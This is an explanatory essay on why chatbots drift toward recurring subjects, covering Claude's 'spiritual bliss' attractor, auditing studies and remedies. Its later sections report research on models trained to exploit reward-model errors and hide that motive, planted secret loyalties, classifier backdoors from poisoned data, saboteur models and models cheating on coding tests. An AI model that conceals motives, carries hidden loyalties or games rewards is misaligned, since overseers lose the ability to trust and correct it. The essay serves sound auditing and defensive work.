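The table compares two invented models. Both have a 5% chance per turn of moving onto the subject, but they differ in how easily they leave it.

| | 0.5% chance of leaving | 50% chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| On the subject after one turn | 5% | 5% |
| On the subject after thirty turns | 74% | 9% |
| On the subject in the long run | 91% | 9% |
| Touched it at some point in thirty turns | 79% | 79% |
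| Average length of a stay | 200 turns | 2 turns |

Both models would have the same mention rate in a test of single answers, and also in a search for the subject anywhere in a thirty-turn transcript. Only the first model has an attractor, and a tester has to look at where conversations end up to find it. A fixed $b$ is a simplification, because in real conversations the chance of leaving the subject probably falls as text about it accumulates.

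### Two copies of Claude

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the report Anthropic published with the models in May 2025, describes the best-known example. Anthropic connected two copies of Opus 4, gave them no task, and recorded 200 conversations of thirty turns each. In 90–100% of them, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors".

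The word "consciousness" occurred in every transcript, 96 times on average. Some other averages are less informative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but one transcript contained 2,725, about 91% of the total.

Opus 4 also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests that gave it a specific task or role. One test began with Claude planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with it writing about a "gateless gate". If the chance of entering the state is the same at every turn, 13% in 50 turns means about 0.3% per turn. For most open conversations to reach it within 30 turns, the chance must be at least 2.3% per turn. Having a task therefore seems to have made Claude at least eight times less likely to enter the state on each turn.

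When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, the copies ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the mantras and silences. The later stages therefore depend partly on a setup that makes each copy keep replying after the conversation has naturally ended.

Ordinary users probably saw little of this. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations from early testing with real users and flagged 1,787 in which Claude showed extreme happiness. Philosophical exchanges about consciousness made up 3.87% of those, or roughly 70 conversations. That is about 0.03% of all the conversations screened, far below 90%, though the screen would have missed calmer discussions of consciousness.

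### Later Claude models and two philosophers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview repeats the experiment with several generations of Claude. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none by models from the 4.5 generation onward. Opus 4.6 instead tended to finish by exchanging single emoji (57% of conversations), and Mythos Preview with a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end (55%).

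The fall from 72% to under 5% makes the change look larger than it was. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations went into a separate category, "uncertainty", and the model was mostly uncertain about its own experience. In a typical opening, one copy asks the other, "What's your experience like right now?" Counting these conversations as talk about consciousness would make the fall much smaller.

Mythos Preview also returned to particular thinkers. It brought up Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy, and when users asked for more it gave replies such as "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." It cited the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay "What is it like to be a bat?" when explaining why it would like to develop an art experience about the senses of animals. Nagel also turned up when Anthropic's researchers examined discussions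 of consciousness with a tool that puts a model's activations into words.

On this evidence neither philosopher is an attractor, because the mentions come from separate conversations and nobody describes chats that drift toward Fisher and stay there. They may be topical emphasis, but Anthropic gives no mention rate and no reference to compare it with. People who write about animal experience routinely cite Nagel, so his lift could easily be close to 1. Fisher is the better candidate for topical emphasis, since philosophers discuss him much less. Anthropic presents these observations as illustrations, and they need some care even as anecdotes. The day after publication, it removed a quotation from the same part of the card because the quotation came from Opus 4.6.

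### Other companies' models

Models from other companies drift too, though often toward different subjects. A post on the Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes thirty-turn conversations between copies of the same model, started with five open prompts such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." GPT-5.2 designed frameworks and repeatedly refined them. When the prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, the copies discussed how gyms grade their routes and ended up repeating "Grades are local." A commenter who tried GPT-4o got pages about stakeholder engagement. With only five conversations per model, these results are more useful for suggesting patterns to investigate than for measuring them. Another commenter noticed that the Opus 4.5 transcripts seemed to come from a different system prompt than the one reported.

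Ko and Geiping (2026) studied debates more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had models from six companies debate twenty controversial topics. In each twenty-turn debate, they told one participant to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They converted each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for its topic, so the remainder mostly reflected how the model argued.

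When two copies of one model debated, their responses were similar to those of other models at first, then became more distinctive. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and repeated runs ended with similar responses. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku's partners shifted toward its style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily toward its partners' styles. The paper describes differences in style and behaviour and reports no spiritual themes, so these attractors concern manner rather than topic.

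The score that Ko and Geiping use for separation is weaker evidence than they suggest. For model $A$, it divides the average squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model $B$ by the spread of its own end points. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two spreads and $D$ is the distance between the two centres, this works out as

$$S(A)=\frac{D^2+W_A+W_B}{W_A}.$$

The paper treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula cannot give less than 1, and two models with identical clouds of end points would score 2. Four of the eight models in its table score below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs support the claim better.

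In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the spiritual state itself. They told two copies of a model that they were AI agents with "complete freedom to explore", opened with "Hello!" and recorded 60 messages. They ran five of these conversations with each of seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B reached what the researchers count as bliss within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

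These results depend on a six-phase scale that runs from "initialization" through philosophy and gratitude to "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". The researchers borrowed it from a project called Recursive Labs, which had applied it using rules and human review. The researchers instead used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, as the judge. They included the expected result in its instructions, which name the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" and state that conversations between AIs tend to converge on it.

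The scale also can't register a conversation that settles on a different subject. Grok's sample dialogue turns to an imaginary lawsuit over a flood and stays with it through a series of motions, with message after message opening "Let's stay inside the flood docket". That looks like a strong attractor, but the judge put it in phase 1, as if the conversation had never left its starting point. At the other end of the scale, the ever shorter messages of two copies saying goodbye look a lot like symbolic compression. To address this, the researchers accepted the final phase only if a dialogue had first spent some time in phase 4 or above, which helps but doesn't exclude a long, grateful farewell.

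Anthropic found no blissful endings from the 4.5 generation onward, yet Lopez-Sola and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 among the models that reach bliss. The choice of scale may explain the difference. Anthropic was counting capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. The Sonnet 4.5 dialogue that Lopez-Sola and colleagues print ends with lines about peaceful silence, which count as bliss on the borrowed scale but do not fit Anthropic's description. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used a different prompt, and their dialogues were probably longer.

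### Four explanations of the drift

The simplest explanation is that repetition amplifies a slight bias. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to asking ChatGPT to copy a picture, then copy the copy, hundreds of times. Each copy changes the people slightly in the same direction, until they become grotesque caricatures. For this to happen in a conversation, the model must have a slight bias toward a subject, each answer must become part of the next prompt, and nothing must correct the drift. If each turn strengthened the bias by 10%, it would be 17 times as strong after thirty turns. A bias too small to affect a single answer on an unrelated subject could then dominate a long conversation.

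Astral Codex Ten attributes the lean toward spirituality to character training, in which a developer deliberately shapes a model's personality. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the model filled in the rest of the character, which came out as "kind of a hippie". Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish broadly accept this account in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman says that fine-tuning teaches models to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted, and that fifty turns of this produce "mantras and spiral emojis".

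A third explanation is pretraining. The corpus contains a great deal of fiction about AIs, many of which wonder whether they are conscious, and it now also contains real chatbot transcripts. When two copies of a model talk and it is clear that both are AIs, they may continue that kind of story. *llms roleplay characters* points out that the first chatbots had no examples of their own role to imitate, whereas current models have plenty, and cites evidence that current models do imitate them.

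The last explanation is that the chatbots have no task. Developers train chatbots to respond to someone who wants something. When two chatbots talk and neither makes a request, they have only the conversation and each other to discuss, and discussing each other's nature soon leads to consciousness.

The four explanations are compatible, but they lead one to expect different things.

| Explanation | Base models | Other companies' models | A changed opening |
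|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified bias | Drift toward whatever bias they have, or loop | Drift, each to its own subject | Delays the drift |
| Character training | No spiritual drift | Spiritual drift only where the character is similar | Little effect while the character holds |
| Stories about AI | Spiritual drift when the text presents two AIs | Much the same drift everywhere | Less drift if the speakers aren't AIs |
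| Missing task | No particular drift | Talk about themselves or the exchange | A lasting task prevents it |

None of these studies ran the conversations with a base model. The nearest evidence is in the Alignment Forum post, which tested Olmo models at several points in their training. After supervised fine-tuning, copies repeated empty offers of help to each other word for word. Early in reinforcement learning they discussed physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four out of five conversations had turned into lines such as "(Just being. Together.)". The post suggests that long conversations may push a model back toward the behaviour of its base model. That fits the repetition, but the meditative endings became more common as the model moved further from its base. The increase also counts somewhat against the corpus explanation, since the corpus was the same throughout. Because Olmo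 3's reinforcement learning relied heavily on automatic checks, the result also suggests that a model can become meditative without much effort to shape its character.

Other companies' models fit the idea of an amplified bias fairly well. They return to different subjects, some of which resemble what the same company's models write about in single answers. Kwon and Zou found that, when given no topic, DeepSeek's models often produced religious text and OpenAI's open models mostly produced programming and mathematics, which are not far from GPT-5.2's frameworks. The match is loose, because these were different versions and Qwen's models in the same study tended to write multiple-choice questions. If character explains the spiritual phases, it must also explain why three models from other companies reached them and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Those companies may also train for warmth,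 or their models may have learned from text that Claude wrote. Lopez-Sola and colleagues warn that the models they studied share training text and may descend partly from one another, so the four that reached the same subject are not independent cases.

The results for changed openings look contradictory at first. All five dialogues that Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran with DeepSeek V4 Flash reached bliss when the opening was "Hello!", but none of three did when it was an arithmetic problem. They also ran just one dialogue with the speakers prompted to be tax accountants and one with tax evaders, and neither reached bliss. These results make it hard to accept their suggestion that the attractor reflects dialogue itself and not a particular model or prompt. But other attempts to change direction failed. Bowman wrote prompts meant to produce dark prophecies like some he had seen in transcripts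 online, and mostly got bliss. In the Alignment Forum post, copies of GPT-5.2 had a long list of prohibitions against frameworks, protocols and decision trees, but were building a decision procedure by turn 22.

Whether a conversation drifts seems to depend on whether the opening supplies work for every turn. Bowman describes models that discuss a subject until they reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the discussion, and only then move on to bliss. A chat about climbing runs out, and so does a safety test once Claude has played its part, which would account for the 13%. An arithmetic drill doesn't run out, because there is always another sum. This is the best evidence that models drift because they lack a task, although it explains when a conversation drifts better than where it goes. GPT-5.2, for example, also had no task but responded by inventing one.

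Fish objects that if repetition simply amplified the talk about consciousness, the philosophy should keep getting deeper, but the conversations move from philosophy to manic joy and then to near silence. The silence, at least, may just follow from the models having said goodbye when neither can leave. Mythos Preview did something similar without a second model. When Anthropic's testers repeatedly sent it the word "hi", it typically gave about seven confused replies, then began a story, a series of fun facts or a newsletter and built it up over 50 to 100 turns, until its messages shrank to one or two emoji each. The testers' messages could not have reflected the model's enthusiasm, so its own earlier answers must have been enough to sustain the escalation.

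The idea that models get the subject from their pretraining text has the weakest support. Descriptions of the bliss state spread widely after May 2025, giving later models more to imitate, but later Claude models reached it less often. However, Anthropic may have trained against it, and the pretraining text could still supply the vocabulary once a conversation is heading that way. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that GPT, Claude and Gemini models all described having experiences when a prompt kept directing them to attend to their own processing. Because the prompt supplied the subject, this doesn't show that the models favor it, but it does show that models can produce such descriptions even if they don't drift to the subject by themselves. Training after pretraining is the most likely reason that one model turns to the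 subject unprompted while another designs frameworks. Bowman cautions that even successive Claude models differ in both pretraining text and fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show which change altered where their conversations end up.

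## Telling deliberate influence from accident, and correcting it

Anthropic said that Claude's "spiritual bliss" state had emerged without intentional training. But the company knew about the state before releasing the model and described it in a public report. Calling the state an accident leaves out these facts. It is more informative to ask whether anyone intended the emphasis, whether anyone knew about it, whether that person was entitled to decide, and whether users were told.

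| Case | Intended? | Known? | Entitled? | Users told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude, an advertised personality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI's guidelines for its raters | Grok's stance, yes; how often it raises a subject, unclear | The guidelines, yes; their effect, unclear | Yes | Only through the press |
| The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 | An answer on South Africa, yes; its spread to baseball, unclear | By whoever made the change | No | After users had noticed |
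| The reward behind OpenAI's goblins | No | Not at first | Nobody decided on goblins | After OpenAI had traced it |

Knowing that influence was deliberate isn't enough to tell whether it is objectionable. Golden Gate Claude was the most heavily steered chatbot of the four, but nobody had reason to complain, because people used it to hear about the bridge. Rater guidelines come from people authorized to write them, but users who don't know about the guidelines can't allow for their influence, just as they couldn't allow for a rogue employee's.

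### Hard cases

A habit that began by accident can become one the developer knowingly accepts, even if the model doesn't change. Nobody at OpenAI intended GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, but employees had noticed the habit by the time the company released the model, and OpenAI had decided to accept the defect.

That hardly matters for goblins, but it could matter a lot for something profitable. Suppose a company discovers that its travel assistant mentions one hotel chain, an advertiser, three times as often as a human agent would, though the company did nothing to cause this. If it leaves the emphasis alone because a fix would cost too much, it has knowingly accepted an accident, but if it does so because the chain is pleased, the emphasis is intended from that day on. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the company would be disappointed if the emphasis disappeared by itself.

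A guideline can sound neutral and still have a foreseeable tilt. Suppose a company tells its raters to prefer answers that cite official sources. In a country whose government controls the news, this will favour the government's account, and probably the subjects it likes to discuss. The person who wrote the rule may never have thought of that, so whether the company "knew" depends on whether knowing includes what it could easily have found out. Holding the company to that standard seems fair where an outsider could predict the tilt from the text of the rule, since the company could then check for it with a few thousand matched pairs and an AI grader. It would be unfair as a general standard, because any guideline affects more subjects than a company could test.

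Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions is an even harder case to judge. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and emerged from the model's knowledge of its origins. If so, nobody chose the behavior, even though it served the owner as an instruction would have. Benefiting from a chatbot's emphasis is therefore weak evidence of having arranged it.

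### A procedure for finding the cause

Tests of a model can show how the topic got into its responses, but not what its developers wanted. An investigator can use the results to decide which records to ask for, such as the log of prompt edits or the names of the people who designed a reward. It makes sense to begin with the easiest steps.

| Step | Informative result | What it rules out | Who can take it |
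|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the mention rate on unrelated prompts, in new conversations, with search and memory off | No lift | A general habit, though not one confined to long chats or a narrow kind of request | Anyone |
| Remove the system prompt | The subject remains | The prompt as the only cause | Anyone, for open models; only partly for others |
| Compare checkpoints from successive stages | No rise at some stage | That stage as the main cause | The developer; anyone, for Olmo 3 |
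| Search the training data for the subject | No examples | Direct imitation, though not transfer through unrelated text | The developer; anyone, for open datasets |
| Score matched answers with the reward model | No bonus for the subject | A reward for the subject itself, though not for something that tends to come with it | The developer; anyone, for public reward models |

If the subject instead disappears when the tester removes the system prompt in the second step, the preference may still come from training, as it did in the Qwen student that named wolves mostly under the default prompt. The tester should therefore also give the prompt to an unrelated model. If that model brings up the subject too, the prompt alone is enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the prompt is probably triggering something in the first model's weights.

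Comparing checkpoints can also mislead about which training stage made a topic more common. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% during fine-tuning and a rise from 0.1% to 1% during reinforcement learning are about equally large in log-odds, but the second adds ten times as many mentions, so reinforcement learning will seem responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can rarely compare checkpoints of commercial chatbots. They can compare successive released versions, but those may differ in data, rewards and prompts all at once.

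The five steps only narrow down the possible causes. To confirm one, the developer has to retrain the model without it and check whether the habit still appears.

### Tracing a habit to training examples

A developer who can't guess what to search for needs a method that starts from the behaviour and works back to the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes two kinds. Text matching looks for passages that an answer shares with the training data, so it finds memorised text. Gradient methods estimate how much each example changed the model. Suppose training takes a step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$. The step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $L(z)$ is the model's error on that example. The error on some behaviour $b$, such as a sentence about a goblin, then changes by about

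$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(b).$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example made the goblin sentence more likely. Adding up these changes over the whole training run gives the example a score. In principle, this score could identify a list of numbers that trained a model to favor owls, which a text search would not find.

The scores can be unreliable, at least for reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Nautiyal briefly fine-tuned the model on the pair, then gave a bonus to some early rollouts containing the answer, and so knew which rollouts were responsible. In an earlier, very similar set-up, retraining without such rollouts had lowered the rate of the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random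 rollouts had changed nothing.

Gradient methods picked out the responsible rollouts at four to five times the rate of chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model was learning anything at all. When Nautiyal scored individual rollouts, the results changed between training runs, and even between two batches of answers from the same model.

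This was one small model with one planted word. Still, OpenAI's cruder approach of comparing the average reward of rollouts with and without "goblin" looks like the better place to start when the habit is a searchable word.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and researchers traced this accident to its training data with the help of a tool described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilding accurate. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

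### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A chatbot's own explanation of why it keeps mentioning something is unreliable. It has no record of its training to consult, and it produces the explanation in the same way as any other text.

In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all of them and trained it to exploit 47. The resulting model put chocolate into a sushi recipe. When asked why, it answered vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour, which is plausible but has nothing to do with the real reason.

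This model had also learned to conceal its motive, so it isn't typical. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *AuditBench*, where they trained habits into a large set of models. Their summary of the work reports that, before any training in concealment, models that had learned a habit from documents describing it admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models that had learned from example conversations. Commercial chatbots also learn much of their manner from example conversations, so a chatbot's failure to confess is weak evidence that it has no hidden habit. Reading the reasoning that some models write out before answering doesn't help much either, since Anthropic found in 2025 that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

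Training can improve models' reports of their own habits. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known habits, such as referring to tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single small set of extra weights that made all of these models describe their habits. With these weights attached, 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models gave a correct description, but models with no planted habit tended to make one up. A copy of the chocolate model, also with the weights attached, named 16 of its 52 habits and never the aim behind them. A developer can use such a report as a lead and check it by counting mentions of the topic.

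### How often auditors succeed

The chocolate model was built for a game in which Anthropic gave it to four teams of researchers who knew only that something might be wrong with it. The three teams that also received a sample of its training data discovered that it was exploiting errors in reward models, while the team without the data failed to discover this.

The quickest team needed 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It used a sparse autoencoder, the tool behind Golden Gate Claude, to look for suspicious features. Anthropic later found the same documents with an ordinary search of the training data for text about AI systems with worrying behaviour. The search worked less well when it started from a symptom, a chocolate omelette recipe the model had written. That query returned other recipes, whereas the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about errors in reward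 models. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and a real chatbot's habits may not come from a small, easily recognized set of documents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* also points out that people can't play the same game twice, so later studies mostly use AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's version of the chocolate game, an agent without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time when it could read activations as text. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

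*AuditBench* covers a wider range of targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 habits in two ways and trained the models to conceal it in two ways, which makes 56 models. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, a generous rule that doesn't penalise false alarms.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well on habits that showed up in normal answers. In 60 of 64 runs, for example, it identified a model that gave too much weight to animal welfare. It rarely caught a model that gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed this habit, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent identified the habit in 29 of 32 runs on the models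 with weaker training in concealment.

The most successful tool in that study raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target continued without any chat format. When the agent had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, largely because it rarely wrote any. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some targets and distracted the agent on others. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for their introspection adapter, barely above 58.0%, although the best rival in their own comparison reached only 53%.

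| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams, Anthropic's 2025 game | Model and training data | All three found the aim |
| One human team, same game | Model only | Failed |
| AI agent, Anthropic's 2026 game | Activations put into words, no training data | 12–15% |
| AI agent, *AuditBench* | Chat | 35.5% |
| AI agent, *AuditBench* | Chat and varied openings without chat format | 58.0% |
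| AI agent, *AuditBench* | Chat and introspection adapter | 59% |

The rates for the two games aren't comparable, because finding one motive behind dozens of habits is harder than finding one habit. Within *AuditBench*, how a model was trained mattered about as much as which tool was used. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training.

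*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's real pre-release audit on five models, three of them saboteurs. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. However, the saboteurs hadn't been trained to conceal themselves, so the task was closer to spotting an obvious habit than a well-hidden aim.

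### Secret loyalties

The hardest case is a model whose makers designed the influence to evade all of these tests. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a *secret loyalty* as one where someone has intentionally caused a model to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a government, a company or one executive. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended Grok 4 to search for Musk's posts, so those searches would not qualify. The definition sensibly applies whether or not the person responsible had the authority to influence the model, since a chief executive might have the authority to order the training and still have a reason to hide it.

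Such loyalties differ in what triggers them and what they make the model do. They range from a password that produces one fixed output to a model that looks for opportunities in every conversation and decides for itself how to exploit them. Nobody has shown that current methods can produce the more complex kind. Lamerton and Roger built narrow loyalties into Qwen models in 2026, and auditors with realistic access could not tell these models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

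A mention rate is of little use here, because a chatbot can serve one car maker by finding faults in its rivals' cars without ever naming the company it favours. The chatbot may also act on this loyalty very rarely. If it does so on one prompt in a million, a tester needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Whoever planted the loyalty may also have access to the safeguards. The research agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier meant to block harmful requests.

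But a secret loyalty has to favour somebody, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this gives defenders a way to look for it. The list of plausible beneficiaries is limited, starting with the developer, its executives and its government. If a loyalty affects the answers to half of all questions about a certain merger, five such questions have a 97% chance of triggering it at least once. The tester can ask the same questions about a comparable merger between other companies and compare the answers. This wouldn't help against a loyalty that only a password activates. The best protection against that is probably strict control over who can change the training data.

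### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-instruction | Minutes | May block legitimate mentions | Ends when someone removes it |
| Data filtering | The next training run | Loses useful examples | Good if the habit has a concentrated source |
| Changed reward | The next round of reinforcement learning | May lose the quality the reward was for | Stops further growth but doesn't undo it |
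| Retraining from before the habit | Weeks or months | May change other behaviour | Best, unless the new data carries the habit |

The obvious emergency measure is an instruction against the habit, like the one OpenAI gave Codex. But the habit can return wherever the instruction is missing, and sometimes even where it is present. Copies of GPT-5.2, for example, built frameworks despite being told not to.

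The evidence on filtering training data is mixed. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a fault that Olmo 2 learned from its preference pairs. The model complied with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They used the model's activations to rank the pairs by how much each contributed to the fault. Retraining without the top-ranked pairs reduced the fault by 63%, and keeping those pairs but switching their labels reduced it by 78%.

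Switching the preferred answer in some pairs can reduce a bias more than deleting those pairs. Suppose raters preferred the answer with a lighthouse in 600 of 1,000 pairs, a lead of $\ln(600/400)\approx0.41$. Deleting 100 of the 600 leaves a lead of $\ln(500/400)\approx0.22$. Switching those 100 instead makes the count 500 to 500, which removes the lead. But some of the switched answers really were better, and the model now learns to avoid them.

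Rosser and Lee got much worse results in their post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried several ways of tracing an Olmo model's habits to its fine-tuning examples, but for most habits, deleting the examples these methods picked worked no better than deleting examples at random. One habit was telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling", but deleting the 10% that looked most responsible made no difference. A commenter could not reproduce one of their starting figures, so the details may change. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), deleting up to 60,000 examples had only a weak effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked on other behaviours.

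These habits probably come from different kinds of sources. Olmo 2's fault came from particular bad pairs. An assistant's general manner seems to come from almost everywhere in the data, and Rosser and Lee could reproduce most such habits by training on a narrow slice of it. Deleting the obvious examples can't remove a habit that the model also learns from the remaining ones. A developer may instead need new answers from a different teacher, which worked for Engels and Nanda where deletion failed.

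Developers can also screen data before training on it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) shows how to find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that don't. The researchers then estimated how far each example in a set of real conversations would push a model in that direction. Training on the highest-scoring examples strengthened the trait, even after a language model had removed those that openly displayed it. Requests for romantic role-play, for instance, activated the direction for sycophancy. The main tests covered sycophancy, invented facts and "evil". The method should also work for a subject such as goblins, since the Golden Gate Bridge has a direction, but these experiments don't establish that.

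Under the growth equation for the goblins, removing the reward bonus stops the habit from growing but doesn't reduce it. If training raised the rate from 0.01% to 1%, a penalty as large as the old bonus would need about as much training again to bring it back down. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the bonus was introduced is better, if the developer has kept one.

Two newer methods try to stop the model from learning the habit during training. In the *Persona vectors* experiments, pushing a model's activations away from a bad trait after training removed the trait but made the model less capable. Pushing them toward the trait during training worked better, with little or no loss of ability. Because the push already produces the trait, the weights don't have to change to match the examples, and the developer removes the push afterwards. *Inoculation prompting* replaces the push with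 a written request for the trait. Anthropic trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tests, with prompts that asked for cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. A developer who can't replace examples full of goblins could similarly add a request for goblins to each prompt, though the model might still mention them readily whenever a prompt hints at whimsy.

### Rules on hidden steering

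The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the model not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes another section, "No other objectives", as OpenAI's commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, one of which is to be honest and transparent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the red-line principles unchanged, so the commitments against hidden steering have probably survived in some form. But they cover only what OpenAI intends, and training can still reward steering without anyone noticing.

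A US executive order of July 2025 says that developers of chatbots bought by the federal government "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. An accidental political slant doesn't violate this rule, and neither does a hidden preference for a brand. A second principle in the order, that models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, applies whatever the developer intended.

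*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the guidance for carrying out the order, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, materials for users, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask about system prompts, training after pretraining, tests for bias and changes made by resellers. The guidance discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions for applying the guidance. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

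Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that sellers can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The required documents would reveal little about how much a chatbot emphasizes particular topics. An agency that wanted to know would have to ask the optional questions or count mentions itself.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025, with a deadline of August 2027 for models already on the market. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. This could reveal that a developer relied heavily on one publisher, but not that ten examples in a thousand mentioned Guatemala. A list of domains also misses text copied to other sites, and would have missed most of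 the Chinese state-media text that Waight and colleagues found.
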